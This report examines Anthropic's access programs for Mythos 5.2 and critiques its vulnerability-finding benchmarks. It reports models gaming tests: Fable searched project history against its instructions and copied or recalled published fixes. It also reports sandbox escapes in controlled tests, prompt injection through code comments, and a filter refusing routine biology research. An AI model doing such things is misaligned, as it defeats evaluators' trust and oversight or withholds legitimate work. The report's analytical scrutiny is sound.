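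A firm that tests a client's network needs two approvals. The firm applies, not the client, and it needs Red Team Access because it will break into systems. As evidence, it can show, in its own name, a recent CVE credit, the right to assign CVE numbers, full membership of the international incident-response forum FIRST, or a testing accreditation such as CREST. A smaller firm with none of these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its testing services, employs two testers with recognized certificates, and supplies a redacted report, work agreement or client reference from the past 12 months.

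At this point the firm may use Mythos only on its own systems. To test the client's network, it must register a managed service, which takes about another week. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model, review the results and give the client a finished report. The client can't prompt Mythos or see its raw answers. If both reviews finish on schedule, the firm would wait about three weeks in total, so it can't join the program to meet an urgent request. It may also need the client's consent to data retention, since the zero-retention exception covers only internal work. Bug bounty hunters who work independently and follow the bounty's rules don't need the second approval, because Anthropic counts their work as internal use.

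The third team works for an electricity company and wants to know whether an intruder could open circuit breakers from the control room's network. Testing attacks on the grid controls falls under Specialized Access, so the team has to prove its authority to test them and list the tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Red Team Access would probably be enough to test the company's office network. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify the company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects most such operators to need only Defense Access.

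Even then, causing physical damage is still prohibited. The team would have to design the test so that a successful attack harms nothing, for example by running it on a copy of the control system. No more than 25 people could take part, and the company couldn't give a start date because Anthropic sets no target time for these reviews.

### Claude Security and output-only access

Enterprise customers don't need to join the CVP to benefit from Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a code-scanning product. An administrator turns it on, and a user selects a repository to scan. Mythos reads the code and returns a list of findings. Each finding includes confidence and severity ratings, a suggested fix, and a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw.

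The flaw in the hospital's results page would probably be categorized as CWE-639, which covers programs that let users access other people's records by changing an identifier. The user can open the finding in Claude Code and work on a fix with any model the hospital already has there. Users can reach Mythos only through the scanner, and a person must approve every patch. At the August launch, Anthropic billed scans as ordinary usage, with no extra fee.

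Anthropic argued for this arrangement in August, saying the risk is much lower if users can receive only a patch or a security alert. With direct access, a malicious user can keep rewording a request and build on partial answers until the model helps with an attack.

This argument is sound for exploits, the area where Mythos 5.1 most outperformed the generally available Opus 5. A scanner that returns only flaws and patches doesn't give customers access to that ability.

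The argument is weaker for the findings themselves, because a list of flaws shows an attacker where to look, as do the changed lines in a patch. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but a customer could copy an open-source program into its own repository and scan it to find flaws in software that many others run. Anthropic's August announcement does not explain how the company checks ownership.

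Customers can also influence the model through the material they give it to read. Someone could try to steer Mythos by hiding instructions in a program's comments. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its task, but it published no test of them with the announcement. Still, an attacker limited to hidden comments and fixed report fields has a much harder job than one who can chat with the model.

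Anthropic applies the same reasoning to security companies that want to build Mythos into their products. It calls a product constrained if customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for constrained products in October but now does, though the products must be limited to defensive work and have data retention switched on. It still doesn't accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

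Open-source projects can also sign up for OSS Scanner, which Anthropic (2026) launched in October. It regularly scans them for free with the company's strongest models, and maintainers get the results without having to run Mythos themselves. On the same day, Anthropic started a program for defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. The program combines the company's models with on-site engineers and research on current threats.

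### AWS GovCloud and the arms-export rules

Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced the arrival of Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud on 30 November. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were already available there; AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026) dates Fable 5.1's arrival to 1 September. The November release added a model with reduced cybersecurity safeguards for teams whose code may not leave a controlled environment.

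Much of that code falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data, such as the software that guides a missile. Showing this data to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. If a contractor uploads guidance software to an ordinary cloud service and a foreign engineer there can read it, the contractor may have broken the law. Encryption is only a partial fix, because an AI model has to process the code in readable form to find its flaws.

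AWS designed GovCloud for agencies and contractors that handle such data. US citizens run its daily operations, according to *Anthropic网安模型进入美政府云，机构称已查出12.9万漏洞* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One defense and aerospace customer, whose reasoning AWS published, concluded that Amazon's ordinary US regions could also lawfully support this work if the customer configured them properly. That is one company's reading of the rules, and many agencies will prefer a service built for the purpose.

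ITAR applies here to the customer's data, not to Mythos. It is separate from the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which restricted who could use the models themselves. Technical data can fall under ITAR without being classified, and AWS has other regions for classified material. *Anthropic資安AI登陸AWS政府雲 首度支援美軍規機密工作* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, nonetheless presents the opening in its headline as support for secret military work.

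An agency must meet other conditions besides CVP approval to use Mythos in GovCloud. 商傳媒 reports that a security specialist who knows the system must approve any fix before it takes effect. GovCloud customers reach the model through Bedrock. If Anthropic's general rule for Bedrock also applies in GovCloud, only agencies with a data retention exemption can use Mythos there until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are ready.

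Defense contractors hold much of the data that ITAR covers, but Anthropic treats them with more caution as applicants because their main customers are military. Anthropic could accommodate both facts by separating work that protects a contractor's own code from work that develops attack tools for a military client. Its rules for internal and external use already make a similar distinction. A contractor could seek approval to scan its guidance software for flaws, but would need separate approval before using Mythos in anything it delivers to the armed forces.

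## Who can use Mythos 5.2 for biology and medical research

Scientists who want to use Mythos 5.2 for biology apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), which is separate from the CVP. The LSVP gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work, according to a summary published alongside Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Neither program lists Fable among its models.

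Fable probably won't help a research group at the hospital design a protein that stops a virus from entering cells, though it should explain how the virus infects people and help a doctor interpret a patient's test. In August Anthropic listed molecular design among the subjects that Fable 5 passed to an Opus model, and considered Fable not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

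Opus models are only a partial substitute. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models to explain a laboratory method that removes human DNA from patient samples to make microbes easier to detect. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 wrote a report that a molecular biologist graded at 75%, while two Chinese models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, earned 85%. One question graded by one person can't establish which model is best, but the refusal shows that Anthropic's filters can stop routine diagnostic research in models other than Fable.

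### Who may apply

Anthropic's public pages give much less detail about the LSVP than about the CVP. *Real-time cyber safeguards* lists the plans that qualify for each tier and gives examples of security work that needs approval. The Mythos 5.2 product page mentions only that life scientists can apply. It doesn't list qualifying research, required documents, user limits or decision times.

It is unclear whether a scientist can apply as an individual. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September launch post, described both verification programs as serving vetted individuals and organizations, but the current product page mentions only organizations. Independent malware researchers, by contrast, can apply for Defense Access.

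In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had enrolled in the LSVP. In early September, the program was still an invite-only test for advanced researchers, and Anthropic had not published detailed eligibility criteria, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies. By November, Anthropic was inviting life-science researchers to apply.

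At its launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organizations, in both security and biology, according to Anthropic's launch post. The post adds that the company was working with the government to include foreign partners. The Mythos 5.2 page does not say whether foreign laboratories can join the LSVP.

Anthropic developed the LSVP with the US government. In its August and September posts, Anthropic didn't say whether officials review individual LSVP applicants, as they do for the CVP's Specialized Access.

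In 2025, Anthropic let some users work without certain safety classifiers after manually checking whether their organization was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. LSVP applicants probably face similar checks, because anyone who stole an approved researcher's login would get the same reduced safeguards.

IntuitionLabs attributes the lack of published criteria to a concern that writing about biological threats can spread dangerous ideas. This is a good reason to keep the exact line between allowed and blocked experiments private, but a weak reason not to tell applicants which documents they need.

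The data retention rules may also be stricter than those for security teams. Anthropic exempts some CVP customers from data retention but mentions no such exemption for the LSVP. The hospital's researchers should therefore assume that Anthropic will store their prompts for 30 days, and check whether their patients' consent allows this.

Researchers could easily confuse the LSVP with the 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions that Anthropic opened to scientists in August. The subscription offer also has a verification form, and applicants must lead a research group at a university or nonprofit institution. The subscriptions did not include Mythos, and Anthropic said biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to Opus models for now.

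### What approval changes

LSVP approval changes only the safeguards on life-science work. In June, Anthropic planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. By September the company was offering researchers Mythos 5.1 instead, but still said that "all other safeguards remain in place".

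Two people with access to Mythos 5.2 can therefore have different permissions. At the hospital, an approved researcher could get help designing the protein, while a security tester with Red Team Access could get an exploit for the results page. Neither could get help with the other's task, so the hospital presumably needs both approvals if it wants both kinds of help.

It is less certain how far the LSVP reduces the chemistry safeguards. The June plan mentioned them, but later descriptions refer only to biology or the life sciences. Drug development involves a lot of chemistry, so the program probably covers at least that chemistry. A chemist working on industrial materials may not qualify.

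Approved researchers still face some biology filters. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, which IntuitionLabs cites, Mythos 5.1 has classifiers for the same categories of request as Fable 5. One category covers requests that could enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods.

Fable blocks both dual-use and clearly harmful biology requests. The LSVP presumably allows much of the dual-use work but still blocks clearly harmful requests, such as help with a weapon. Unlike the CVP's help page, the Mythos 5.2 product page doesn't list activities that remain prohibited after approval.

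### The risk of biological weapons

Medical research often requires dangerous materials or knowledge. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why a filter that blocked everything that sounds dangerous would also block useful medicine.

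According to the same post, sophisticated attackers know how to disguise harmful work as ordinary research. The post cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Anthropic is therefore concerned about governments with laboratories and trained staff, as well as lone amateurs.

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

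Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and described this in the Mythos 5 system card as a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so staying below CB-2 does not mean the model is safe to release without filters.

Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic again placed it between the two thresholds, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biology safeguards. The company based this on automated tests, experts' attempts to get dangerous help, and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI experts to test whether the models could match human specialists. Because a tabletop exercise is done on paper, it can't show whether people would succeed in a laboratory, where experiments fail for practical reasons that a plan doesn't reveal.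 According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic is helping to pay for a larger study of how much AI helps people with real laboratory work.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the newest automated test for CB-2 known to its authors dated from May, when Anthropic released Opus 4.8. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then. If they do very well on the older tests, the scores will be weaker evidence of how close a model is to CB-2, and the decision will depend more on expert judgment.

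Another outside group, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report and 110 pages of additional material. IntuitionLabs reports that the safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in SecureBio's own test. This figure doesn't show how useful the answers to the other 5.8% would have been to an attacker.

Anthropic's product page for version 5.2 gives no risk level and refers readers to the system card. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research and Mythos 5.2 still requires vetting, so Anthropic almost certainly considers the model to be at CB-1 or above. These restrictions don't show how close it is to CB-2. If it is close, the LSVP has to be very good at choosing its members, because vetting replaces part of the protection that Fable's filters provide.

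### Designing proteins

The best evidence of what researchers could gain from Mythos comes from protein design. A binder is a molecule that attaches tightly to a chosen target in the body and can block it, activate it or deliver something to it. A de novo binder is a small protein designed from scratch on a computer rather than adapted from one found in nature. The hospital's protein would be a binder if it worked by attaching to the virus and covering the part the virus uses to enter cells.

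Researchers often describe a binder's strength by the concentration at which it occupies half of its target molecules, usually given in nanomolar (nM), a unit for very small concentrations. A lower number means tighter binding. At a concentration of 10 nM, a binder with a value of 10 nM occupies half of its targets, while one with a value of 1 nM occupies about 91%, so drugs that bind more tightly can work at lower doses.

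In June, Anthropic reported that its models were already proposing new hypotheses in life-science research. Designing a binder goes further than the viral-shell predictions in the same launch post, because the model has to propose a new protein that a laboratory can make and test.

Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 targets. Anthropic gave the model open-source design tools and sent its designs to two outside organizations for laboratory testing. According to Anthropic, nearly 50% of the designs worked as binders, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. But some targets are much easier than others, so the comparison would be more convincing if human designers had worked on the same 12.

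Anthropic reports that, on three of the targets, the model's binders attached 10 times as strongly as the best entries in competitions run by Adaptyv Bio. This claim is weaker for one target, a surface protein of the Nipah virus, because a footnote limits the comparison to computer-designed entries aimed at one part of the protein. The best of those measured about 8 to 12 nM, where lower values mean stronger binding. Another entry, aimed at a different part, reached about 1.4 nM, roughly equal to the model's best binder.

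The laboratory results are still much stronger evidence than a computer's prediction that a protein will bind, but they don't show that any of the proteins would make a good medicine. A drug also has to be safe, reach the right part of the body and last long enough to work, and most of the testing for these comes after the design stage.

Cost may also limit who benefits. In an earlier demonstration, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target on computing, more than most protein designers can afford, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). Mythos 5.1 then rewrote the code of seven open-source biology models to run up to 2.5 times as fast with identical results. An internal Anthropic research model later made more than 30 such models about four times as fast on average. At that rate, a $10,000 job would cost about $2,500 if nearly all the money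 went to running those models.

Anthropic has also announced a protein-design competition with Adaptyv Bio, with up to $1 million in Claude credits and laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs. The results could provide much more evidence than the first 12 targets.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test called "De novo binder design (24 hr)", compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. The name suggests that a model has 24 hours to design binders from scratch. Anthropic's product page doesn't define the percentage, but it is probably not the share of designs that worked in a laboratory, since that share was nearly 50% for Mythos 5.1 across the 12 targets. The higher score suggests that Mythos 5.2 is better at this kind of task, but it doesn't show how many more working binders a laboratory would get.

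Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on the same test with its safeguards off, above Mythos 5.1 and only 2.5 points below Mythos 5.2. This may be why Opus 5.5 has stronger biology safeguards than earlier Opus models, and why Fable 5.2 sends blocked biology requests to the older Opus 5. For the hospital's researchers, the reduced safeguards may matter more than the choice of model. If the LSVP's Opus access includes Opus 5.5, the researchers could design binders nearly as well without Mythos.

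## How well Mythos 5.2 finds software flaws

Security teams in the CVP can choose between Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and other Claude models. Anthropic's main evidence for how many more flaws Mythos 5.2 would find is CVE Rediscovery, a test in which models look for already published flaws. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the test's 1,829 flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%, according to Anthropic's product page.

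### How a rediscovery test works

Published flaws are useful for testing because testers already know what the model should find. They can have the model search the last version of the program before the repair and compare its report with the known flaw. When a model searches new code and reports nothing, the code may be sound or the model may have missed something.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog "I've done some things", describes a small test of this kind. A software developer collected nine bugs that Mythos had found and recovered the code as it was just before each fix. The developer used Claude Opus 4.7 to confirm that a strong model could recognize each bug when told where to look. The test gives models the same code without that hint, and a model succeeds if it finds the flaw and describes it accurately.

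CVE Rediscovery presumably follows the same outline on a much larger scale, but Anthropic's product page gives only the scores and refers readers to the system card for the method. The method affects what the 89.6% score means. In the example of the hospital's leaky results page, a model could find the missing check fairly easily if it received only the file that handles results, but less easily if it received the whole website.

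A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 20% chance of finding a flaw on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of finding the flaw at least once in ten attempts. A score near 90% could therefore mean that a model finds most flaws on the first attempt or that it needs many attempts.

Someone also has to decide how closely a report must match the published flaw. A lenient grader might count "The website has weak access control" as a find, which is true of the hospital's site but wouldn't tell a programmer what to repair.

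Anthropic ran each model at its highest available effort setting, which lets the model work longest on a problem. A team that uses a lower setting may find fewer flaws than it would expect from the scores.

### Half the misses, or a tenth more finds

If all three models searched for the full set of 1,829 flaws, their scores correspond to these counts:

| Model | Score | Flaws found | Flaws missed |
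|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 89.6% | about 1,639 | about 190 |
| Opus 5.5, safeguards off | 81.3% | about 1,487 | about 342 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.3% | about 1,432 | about 397 |

Mythos 5.2 missed 190 flaws, about half as many as the 397 that Mythos 5.1 missed. It found 1,639, about 10% more than the 1,487 that Opus 5.5 found. Both comparisons are correct, but the first makes the improvement sound much larger.

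The two figures differ partly because they use different older models, but mostly because one is based on misses and the other on finds. Mythos 5.2 found 152 more flaws than Opus 5.5 alone, which is 10% of the 1,487 that Opus found and 44% of the 342 that it missed. It found 207 more than Mythos 5.1, a 14% rise in finds and a 52% fall in misses. Whenever scores are high, the percentage fall in misses is much larger than the percentage rise in finds. For example, a model that improves from 98% to 99% halves its misses but finds only 1% more.

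The more useful figure depends on the reader's purpose. The hospital's team should care about misses, because an intruder may need only one flaw that the team overlooked. A bug bounty hunter is paid for finds, so a 10% gain describes the benefit to that person more accurately.

Mythos 5.2's lead of 8.3 percentage points over Opus 5.5 is too large to be due to chance, which would usually move a score by less than two points on a test with 1,829 flaws. The 3-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 could more easily be due to chance.

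The totals don't show which flaws each model found. Mythos 5.2 may have missed some that Opus 5.5 caught, so a team that ran both might find more than 1,639. Some of the remaining 190 may also be nearly impossible to find, for example because the published description is wrong. If so, the test could show little further improvement in the next model.

The Opus 5.5 figure overstates what most customers would get, because Anthropic measured it with the model's safeguards switched off. CVP members would get results closer to that figure. For members who already use Opus 5.5, the 10% gain in finds is the best available estimate of what they would gain by switching to Mythos 5.2.

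### CyScenarioBench

Anthropic also reports results on CyScenarioBench. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026), a test report from the software-security company Endor Labs, groups it with tests that mostly measure offensive work, such as writing exploits or completing security challenges. The benchmark's name suggests that models work through longer scenarios rather than single flaws.

Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Its 14.6-point gain over Mythos 5.1 is larger than its 11.3-point gain on CVE Rediscovery. Anthropic's product page doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't estimate how much of the gain could be luck.

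The page also lists 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. This score can't be compared directly with the 76% for Mythos 5.2 or the 61% for Mythos 5.1 because, according to a footnote, each laboratory's scores come from different tasks. Mythos 5.2 may have scored higher than GPT-6 Cyber because it is better at finding flaws or because its tasks were easier.

Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with Mythos 5.2 would require giving both models the same tasks, tools and time. The scores for the three Claude models can be compared if, as the footnote implies, Anthropic's models all worked on the same set of tasks. Anthropic lists no CVE Rediscovery score for any OpenAI or Google model, so its published figures don't show whether Mythos 5.2 finds more flaws than competing models.

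### Reports from Mozilla and a security firm

Mozilla has used several Claude models to search the code of its Firefox browser for flaws. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted by Pogorelec, calls Mythos 5.2 "astonishingly good" and says it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery metrics on Firefox. Earlier searches found 22 security-sensitive bugs with Opus 4.6 and 271 with Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*.

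In one respect, Grinstead's report is stronger evidence than a rediscovery score. Mozilla fixes the bugs it finds, so each new model searches code that no longer contains the easier bugs earlier models found. Grinstead says every round has left "fewer, subtler bugs". A model that did twice as well when the remaining bugs were harder to find may have improved by more than a factor of two.

It is weaker in other respects, because Grinstead compares two separate scanning campaigns and doesn't define the metrics. If Mozilla spent twice as much on the second campaign, or searched parts of Firefox that the first one had skipped, it could have found more flaws without a better model. New code could also have introduced more bugs.

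Mozilla may also have improved its harness, the software that gives a model tools and directs its work. PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* credits the harness with making the earlier results possible.

Outside analysts had the same difficulty with Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, compiled the public evidence. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026), Ho found a large, real jump in exploit development, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at discovering flaws, because spending on the search had surged at the same time.

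The second report, which Anthropic passed on, comes from a security firm that Anthropic doesn't name. The firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model it tested.

This is the only published comparison that may include other companies' models, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If four equally good models each had a 50% chance of finding any given bug, and the firm ran each model once, the other three would all miss one in eight of the first model's finds by chance. With only two other models, that would rise to one in four. No one can judge how unusual one in six is unless the firm says how many models it tested and how often it ran them.

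The firm's figure also leaves out confirmed bugs that other models found and Mythos missed. A team that replaced its old model with Mythos for the bugs only Mythos finds could miss some that the old model would have caught.

### Flaws the model may remember

Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of public text, which can include published vulnerabilities. The training data for Mythos 5.2 may include the CVE entry for a flaw, the repaired code, or a blog post that explains both. The model could then name the flaw from memory without analyzing the program, but memory wouldn't help it find flaws in new code.

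Endor Labs found clear cases of this in June, when it asked Fable 5 to repair 200 real vulnerabilities. Compagna concluded that in 33 cases the model had reproduced the published repair from its training. One repair, to the numerical software NumPy, matched all 34 lines of the original, including the programmers' comments. In a repair to an encryption library, Fable added a comment with the flaw's CVE number, which appeared nowhere in the task or the code.

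Mythos 5.2 is a later model in the same line, so it probably remembers some published flaws too. If it had solved 16.5% of CVE Rediscovery from memory, the same share as in the Endor Labs test, its score on the remaining flaws would be about 88%. If it had solved half of the benchmark from memory, its score on the rest would be about 79%. The share it solved from memory could well exceed 16.5%, because a model has to remember much less to point out a flaw than to reproduce its fix.

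A newer model may have read about more recent flaws than older models had, and remembering them would exaggerate its improvement. A model could also look up answers on the internet if it escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which testers run it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape in controlled tests.

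The cleanest way to rule out memorization is to test a model on flaws that became public after its training data ends. All nine bugs in *Will It Mythos?* were chosen this way. Such a test goes out of date quickly, because the next generation of models may have been trained on reports of the same bugs. Mozilla's searches for unreported Firefox bugs avoid the problem altogether, because a model can't have memorized a report that doesn't exist yet.

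### False reports

Anthropic's published CVE Rediscovery scores measure the share of known flaws that a model found, but don't count its false reports. Two models could each find nine of ten known flaws in a hospital's website, one with three false reports and the other with 300. They would get the same score, but the hospital's programmers would probably stop reading the second model's reports.

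Mozilla's engineers wrote that plausible but wrong bug reports impose "an asymmetric cost on project maintainers", according to PPC Land. An open-source maintainer may need hours to disprove a convincing report that someone with an AI model can produce in minutes.

Even correct reports take time to check. When an earlier Claude model searched Firefox for bugs, one Anthropic researcher confirmed the first serious one on a separate machine, and two colleagues then confirmed it again. By the time they had submitted it to Mozilla, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, according to Anthropic.

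A crash is fairly easy to confirm because anyone can run the same input and watch the program fail. The hospital's results page doesn't crash when it shows a stranger's result. It works as its programmers wrote it, so a reviewer has to know who should be allowed to see what in order to recognize the flaw. A model's rate of false reports may therefore be much lower for browser crashes than for flaws of this kind.

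Companies are building tools to do some of this checking. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that Athena, a tool from the security company Chainguard, validated more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour run with Mythos. Most would have let an attacker run commands on a machine without logging in. Chainguard may have used a version earlier than 5.2, and the count leaves out reports that failed validation.

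### The cost of a find

Anthropic publishes the price of Mythos 5.2 but not what it spent to find each flaw in its tests. If a team has Mythos read the same million tokens of code 100 times, looking for a different kind of flaw and writing 50,000 tokens each time, the first pass costs $10. Each later pass costs $2.20 if the system reuses the stored text, which Anthropic bills at $0.20 per million tokens, so the whole search costs roughly $230.

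If the search produces 20 reports, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours checking each, the checking costs $4,000. If five of the reports are real, each real flaw costs about $850, nearly all of it for the engineer's time. If Mythos had reported only those five, each would have cost about $250.

These numbers are invented, and searching a large program could cost far more in tokens. But the example suggests that for a team with a modest search budget, false reports matter more than version 5.2's lower price. A model that finds 10% more flaws could cost more overall if it also produced many more false reports.

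### Finding, exploiting and fixing

Finding a flaw is the first step for both attackers and defenders, and a model's skill at one step doesn't reliably predict its skill at the others. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Mythos 5.1 was no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws but much better at exploiting them.

Writing an exploit is often much harder than triggering the flaw. In one test of 898 real vulnerabilities, researchers gave AI agents an input that triggered each flaw and asked them to extend it into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, or about 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Modern systems have protections that can stop an attacker from turning a crash into control of the machine, and the researchers varied these to see how much they mattered.

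CVE Rediscovery doesn't measure exploit writing, so its scores can't show whether Mythos 5.2 is also better at that. Tests that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1, such as ExploitBench, could show it if the company used the same targets for both versions. Mythos 5.2's higher score on CyScenarioBench suggests some overall improvement in offensive work.

Defenders ultimately need repairs that close the hole and keep the program working. The hospital could stop its leak by deleting the results page, but then patients couldn't see their results. A programmer could add the missing check to the web page but forget the phone app, which would leave the same records exposed.

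Endor Labs tested Fable 5's repairs for both function and security, using tasks from real projects. Fable worked through Claude Code and had up to 40 minutes per task. The repaired programs passed their functional tests in 59.8% of cases but their security tests in only 19.0%. Fable ranked in the middle of the company's list, which suggests that the test is hard for every model.

The score was low partly because Fable ran out of time on 15 tasks, more than any other combination of model and software that Endor Labs had tested. The company also reported results without credit for the repairs it classed as cheating. These included the 33 remembered repairs and four that Fable copied from a repaired version elsewhere on the test computer. Once, Fable searched the project's history for the answer, although its instructions forbade this.

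Fable also repaired four flaws that no earlier combination had repaired. One was in Streamlit, a tool for building web applications. Its error pages repeated the requested address, so an attacker could put a script in the address and the visitor's browser would run it. Fable's fix removed the address from the error pages and recorded it in the server's log instead, so programmers could still investigate errors.

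Another of the four shows how hard it is to judge a repair. A small compressed file could expand enough to overwhelm jwcrypto, a library for encrypted messages. Fable limited the compressed file to 256 kilobytes, as the library's maintainers had done. Its repair passed the test, but a file within that limit could still grow very large, so the maintainers later limited the expanded size too.

The Endor Labs results are now two versions old and come from a company that sells security tools. They cover Fable 5 with one harness and one time limit, so they don't show how well Mythos 5.2 repairs code, but they are a reason not to infer that from a rediscovery score of 89.6%. Compagna also saw no refusals in the 200 tasks, which suggests that Fable's safeguards didn't block ordinary repair work even in June, when they were strictest.

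### Independent tests

Two outside organizations tested Mythos 5.2, but probably not for its ability to find software flaws, because their results appear outside the system card's cybersecurity chapter. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card section by section. A report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, appears in the part on AI autonomy. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute appear in the chapter on whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

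The other outside evidence, from Mozilla and the unnamed firm, became public at Anthropic's launch. Mozilla's engineers know their own code and have little reason to praise a tool that wastes their time. But companies choose which customers to quote at a launch, and they rarely quote those with disappointing results.

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it withheld the details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found because nobody had patched them yet. Withholding the details protects users, but outsiders can't confirm the flaws until those details are public.

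An independent group could still check the main result without secret information. It would need flaws made public after both Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were trained, a fixed budget for each model, and a count of false reports. A few hundred flaws would probably be enough to confirm a gap of eight percentage points. The nine in *Will It Mythos?* are too few, because each one changes a model's score by 11 points. They also can't show how often Mythos fails, because the developer chose only bugs that Mythos had already found.

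## What defenders have found with Mythos models, and how much has been fixed

Defenders had been using earlier Mythos models for seven months when version 5.2 came out, so restricted access has already produced results. Organizations in Project Glasswing searched mainly their own software. Anthropic separately searched open-source programs and reported flaws to the programs' maintainers. Some critics and news reports have combined the two sets of results.

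### The partners' 129,000 vulnerabilities

Some Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic. When the company expanded the CVP in October, it reported about 5,500 more from its own scanning and estimated that the true total was at least five times higher.

The partners counted the flaws themselves, and each presumably applied its own standard for "verified." The word should mean that someone confirmed each flaw after the model reported it, but one partner may have required a working demonstration while another accepted an engineer's opinion that the code was wrong. Two partners could also have counted the same flaw in a component they both use.

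The estimate of the true total is even less certain, and presumably includes some of the roughly 200 partners that did not give figures. It would be too high if the partners that reported had searched hardest, or too low if the largest software companies kept their numbers private.

Even the lower figure is large compared with the public catalogue. Organizations worldwide published about 30,000 CVEs in the same four months, according to the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). The partners' figure is more than four times that, but it could still be accurate, because many flaws never receive a CVE. For example, the hospital with the leaky results page could fix its website without telling anyone, since nobody else runs that code. A large company may have thousands of internal programs that nobody else runs.

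Outsiders can't check the partners' figure or how many of the flaws the partners have fixed. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, an article on the German site KIberblick, Anthropic's public records leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch.

### Booz Allen's twelve-day review

At the consulting firm Booz Allen, a Glasswing partner, one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days. The systems' code filled 138 repositories, which are project folders that hold code and its history. Booz Allen says that a larger team would otherwise have needed several months.

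The analyst covered more than eleven repositories a day, too many for one person to read closely, so most of the analyst's work must have been directing the model and judging its findings. The comparison with a larger team is the firm's own estimate and covers only the review. If the twelve days produced several hundred findings, the programmers responsible for the eight systems would still have had to fix them one by one.

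Ho's June review for Epoch AI cites a similar claim from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Ho warns against treating the partners as neutral, because Anthropic gave them free use of the model.

### Serious flaws made public since April

Epoch AI looked for the effect of these searches in the CVE catalogue. It counted entries from 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco, Linux and Mozilla, and left out other sources because some submit unreliable reports. It included only flaws rated high or critical, which score at least 7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

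In its first analysis, Epoch AI found that the June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A later update by Epoch AI (2026) put June at about 1,550 and July at about 2,500, roughly three and five times the earlier record. The multiple for June fell because organizations had revised older entries, which raised the earlier record from about 440 to about 490.

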